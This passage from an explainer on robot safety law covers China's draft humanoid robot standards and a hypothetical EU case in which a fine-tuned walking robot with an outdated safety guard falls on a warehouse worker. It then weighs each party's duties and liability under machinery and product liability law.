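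China has concentrated on building national standards. It presented a first system early in 2026, with safety and ethics as one of six areas, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian report based on Chinese state media. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the industry ministry published a draft guideline in August that calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028. The standards would include methods for testing robots and a unique identifier for each machine, which could help investigators trace its software history. The guideline itself does not specify how stable a robot must be. China's Civil Code already makes producers liable for harm from defective products.

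### A robot falls on a worker

Suppose a maker sells a walking robot to a warehouse company in an EU country in March 2027. Another firm supplies the guard. In June, the warehouse fine-tunes the policy so that the robot can carry heavier boxes. In September, the robot falls on a worker while carrying one. The log shows that the guard still used its model for lighter boxes and let the robot lean too far before intervening.

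The maker had to assess the robot, policy and guard together before the sale, including planned updates and foreseeable misuse. The warehouse, as an employer, had to provide suitable equipment and keep using it safely. These duties are clear enough that if the warehouse loaded 15 kg when the maker's manual set a limit of 10 kg, it would struggle to defend its decision, with or without the new policy.

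The warehouse may also have become the robot's manufacturer under machinery law, depending largely on what the maker had planned. If the maker provided a fine-tuning tool and approved the heavier boxes, the change was foreseen and the maker should have assessed it. If the manual prohibited fine-tuning and heavier boxes, the change was unforeseen. The change also increased the risk of a fall, and the robot needed a recalculated guard to be safe again. A court could then reasonably find that all three conditions for a substantial modification were met, although it might not consider correcting a guard's model a significant protective measure.

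The case is harder if the maker left the policy's files accessible and the manual did not mention fine-tuning. The warehouse would argue that the maker should have expected customers to use the files, and the maker would reply that leaving them accessible did not amount to permission. On the narrower question of consent, the maker has the stronger position under product liability law, but the test under machinery law is whether the maker foresaw or planned the change.

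Investigators also need to find out whether the fine-tuning caused the fall. They can replay the accident in simulation with the old and new policies, running each policy first with the original guard and then with one that uses the correct load. If the old policy also falls with the original guard, the heavier box is a more likely cause than the fine-tuning. If the new policy stays upright with the corrected guard, the guard's outdated model contributed. These results depend on the simulator, so investigators should first check that it reproduces the recorded fall.

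The worker's first source of compensation is usually a national accident insurance scheme, which the Product Liability Directive leaves unaffected. Some countries, including Germany, largely prevent workers from also suing their employer. The worker can still claim against the maker without proving fault. The maker would argue that the robot was safe until the warehouse changed it. The worker could answer that a safe robot would have detected the heavier load and refused to carry it. The worker could add that the maker could still have supplied an update that added this check.

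The guard's supplier would point out that its software worked correctly for the load stated in its data sheet. This defence is stronger if the supplier told the maker to recalculate the guard for heavier loads and provided an alarm for readings that don't fit the model. It is weaker if the supplier advertised the guard as suitable for any policy and didn't mention the load.

The worker may not be able to claim against the warehouse as a manufacturer, even if machinery law treats the warehouse as one. The Product Liability Directive covers anyone who modifies a product and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service. The directive describes putting into service as relevant to products that were not on the market before their first use, but this robot was already on the market by then. The warehouse also kept the robot for its own use. Its liability as a manufacturer would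 be much clearer if it had sold or leased the modified robot to another company.

| Duty | Who has it | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the robot, policy and guard together before sale | Maker | Clear |
| Assess a guard sold separately | Guard's supplier | Clear; an outside assessment may depend on "self-evolving" |
| Have an outside body assess a frozen walking policy | Maker, if the rule applies | Disputed |
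| Provide safe equipment and respect load limits | Warehouse, as employer | Clear |
| Repeat the conformity assessment after fine-tuning | Warehouse, if the change is a substantial modification | Clear test, but untested for fine-tuned walking policies |
| Describe the policy's failure modes to the warehouse in detail | Maker, if the contract requires it | No direct duty under Article 25 for machinery |
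| Compensate the worker for a defective robot or guard | Maker, and the guard's supplier if the guard was defective | Clear principle; effect of the fine-tuning untested |
| Compensate the worker as the robot's manufacturer | Warehouse | Doubtful while it keeps the robot for its own use |

If several firms are liable, the worker can generally claim the full amount from any of them, and the firms then divide the cost among themselves. Their contracts can affect that split but can't take away the worker's claim. The contracts should therefore state who may fine-tune the policy, which loads the guard's model covers, who recalculates the model after a change and who keeps the logs. The maker can also block the robot from starting unless its policy and guard are an approved pair, which would have stopped the warehouse's robot in June.
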